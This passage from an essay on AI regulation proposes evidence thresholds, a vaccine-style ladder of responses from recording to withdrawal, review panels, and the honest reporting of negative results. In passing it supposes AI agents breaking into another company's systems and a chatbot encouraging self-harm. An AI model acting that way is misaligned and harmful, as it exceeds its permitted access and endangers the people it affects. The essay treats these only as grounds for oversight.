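Kaur applies similar reasoning to the release of new models. If a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that releasing an unsafe one would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, the regulator should want evidence that cuts the odds that the model is unsafe 100-fold. If an unsafe model fails in 1% of runs and an acceptable one half as often, that takes about 915 runs without a failure. If the unsafe model fails once in 10,000 runs and the acceptable one still half as often, it takes about 92,000.

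### A ladder of responses

Officials can set different thresholds for different actions. Vaccine regulators have usually taken minor steps on weak evidence and reserved major ones for strong evidence. The ladder below adapts their practice to AI, though no regulator has adopted it. It uses the grades proposed for case reports, in which 1 means a confirmed event and B means a possible but unproven cause.

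| Step | Evidence needed | Vaccine precedent | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Any report that names a product and an event | VAERS accepts reports without proof of cause | Log a complaint that a chatbot encouraged self-harm |
| Investigate | Several similar cases, or one severe case graded 1B | The CDC looked into ten reports about RotaShield | Preserve the logs, rerun the model and search other records |
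| Warn | Confirmed cases, some independent support, and advice people can follow | The FDA added myocarditis to vaccine labels | Tell psychiatrists to ask patients about chatbot use |
| Restrict | Replication in a particular group or use, or a severe confirmed event if the restriction is temporary | Several countries set age limits for AstraZeneca's vaccine | Turn off a feature for minors |
| Withdraw | Good evidence that the harm outweighs the benefit and that lesser steps won't control it | RotaShield left the market after larger studies | Retire a model version |

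Gupta and colleagues similarly match evidence to action. They think evidence of what a model does can justify monitoring and disclosure, while evidence that its behaviour affects people strengthens the case for restrictions. They want evidence of the cause before anyone relies on a formal argument that a system will stay safe in new conditions.

A severe event can justify skipping steps. After AI agents have broken into another company's systems, their developer should restrict them at once and investigate afterwards. Officials should also give each restriction an end date, as the CDC did when it postponed RotaShield, and state what result would lift it.

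Fixing the ladder in advance makes it harder for a company to demand more evidence each time some arrives, and harder for officials to react to headlines. But report counts shouldn't trigger action automatically, because a rule such as "restrict after 50 reports" would reward anyone who could generate 50 reports. Abraham and colleagues tried to classify the risk from self-driving cars with statistical models of media-reported incidents, and found the models inadequate on their own. They recommend that expert panels use the data to judge which phase a harm has reached, such as rare, expanding rapidly or persistent. They would keep some fixed rules for critical infrastructure and vulnerable people.

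### Who decides, and when to announce

An AI company can act fastest and has the best data, but every false alarm harms its business. A researcher who reports a harm wants it to be real. Neither should have the final say on a restriction. A standing panel of engineers, statisticians and specialists in the harm would be better placed to decide, and it would publish its members' interests and the reasons for its decisions. The company could present evidence but not vote, and it would always be free to act before the panel decided. The panel would need legal power to demand data, because the company could otherwise delay a decision by supplying little.

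If a harm is real, waiting for replication before any announcement leaves people exposed to it. An early announcement should instead be judged by whether people can use the information and whether the evidence supports the advice. The CDC's early announcement about RotaShield passes that test, but Wakefield's advice to use separate vaccines does not. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a quick, less complete report is sometimes justified, though in 2025 they thought the field put too much emphasis on speed.

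Before announcing anything, investigators should save a dated copy of the records they are using. Publicity will bring in new reports, and only data saved before the announcement can't have been affected by it. Investigators should also tell any organisation that the system may have harmed, so that the organisation can preserve its logs.

### Publishing a negative result

"We found no evidence of harm" could describe a study of 3 million conversations or one of 30. A useful report of a negative result includes the number of conversations, the model version and the smallest effect the test could have detected. It might read: "In 3,000 independent conversations with this version, we saw no failures. With 95% confidence, it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations of this kind. We can't rule out rarer failures."

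Reporting the exact numbers of failures and tests takes almost no effort, since the testers already have the figures. Yet when Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models, only one result included both numbers. Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that may benefit if AI developers do more testing, but readers can check the arithmetic.

Negative results also need to be published. Preregistration helps because a publicly registered experiment is hard to abandon quietly, and Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies report more null results than other studies. The journal, company or news outlet that published the original claim should give a failed replication similar prominence. When a replication was too small to settle the question, "inconclusive" is a more honest heading than "debunked".

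### Acting before replication

The best argument for acting early is that some harms leave no time for a second test. If an AI system might help cause a catastrophe, it would be absurd to wait for it to happen twice before acting. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation of tobacco, ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent.

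Summerfield and colleagues answer that people shouldn't judge evidence more generously because the possible outcome is frightening, since this encourages groupthink. They are right about how to judge evidence, but that doesn't settle what to do. In the example of the 200 claims, treating a missed harm as ten times as bad changed which rule was better for withdrawals, but not how many of the claims were true. An official can restrict a system while saying that the claim against it is probably false.

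Precaution can also do harm. Parents who refused the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s thought they were being cautious, but their babies were more likely to catch the disease. Abruptly withdrawing a chatbot could likewise hurt people who rely on it for company or for help with their symptoms. Anyone can argue for almost any precaution by imagining a bad enough outcome. Before restricting a system on unreplicated evidence, officials should therefore have at least a confirmed event or a behaviour that testers can reproduce, along with an estimate of the harm the restriction would cause.

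Officials should order the missing study when they impose the restriction. Otherwise the evidence will be no better when the restriction reaches its end date, and they will have to guess whether to renew it.
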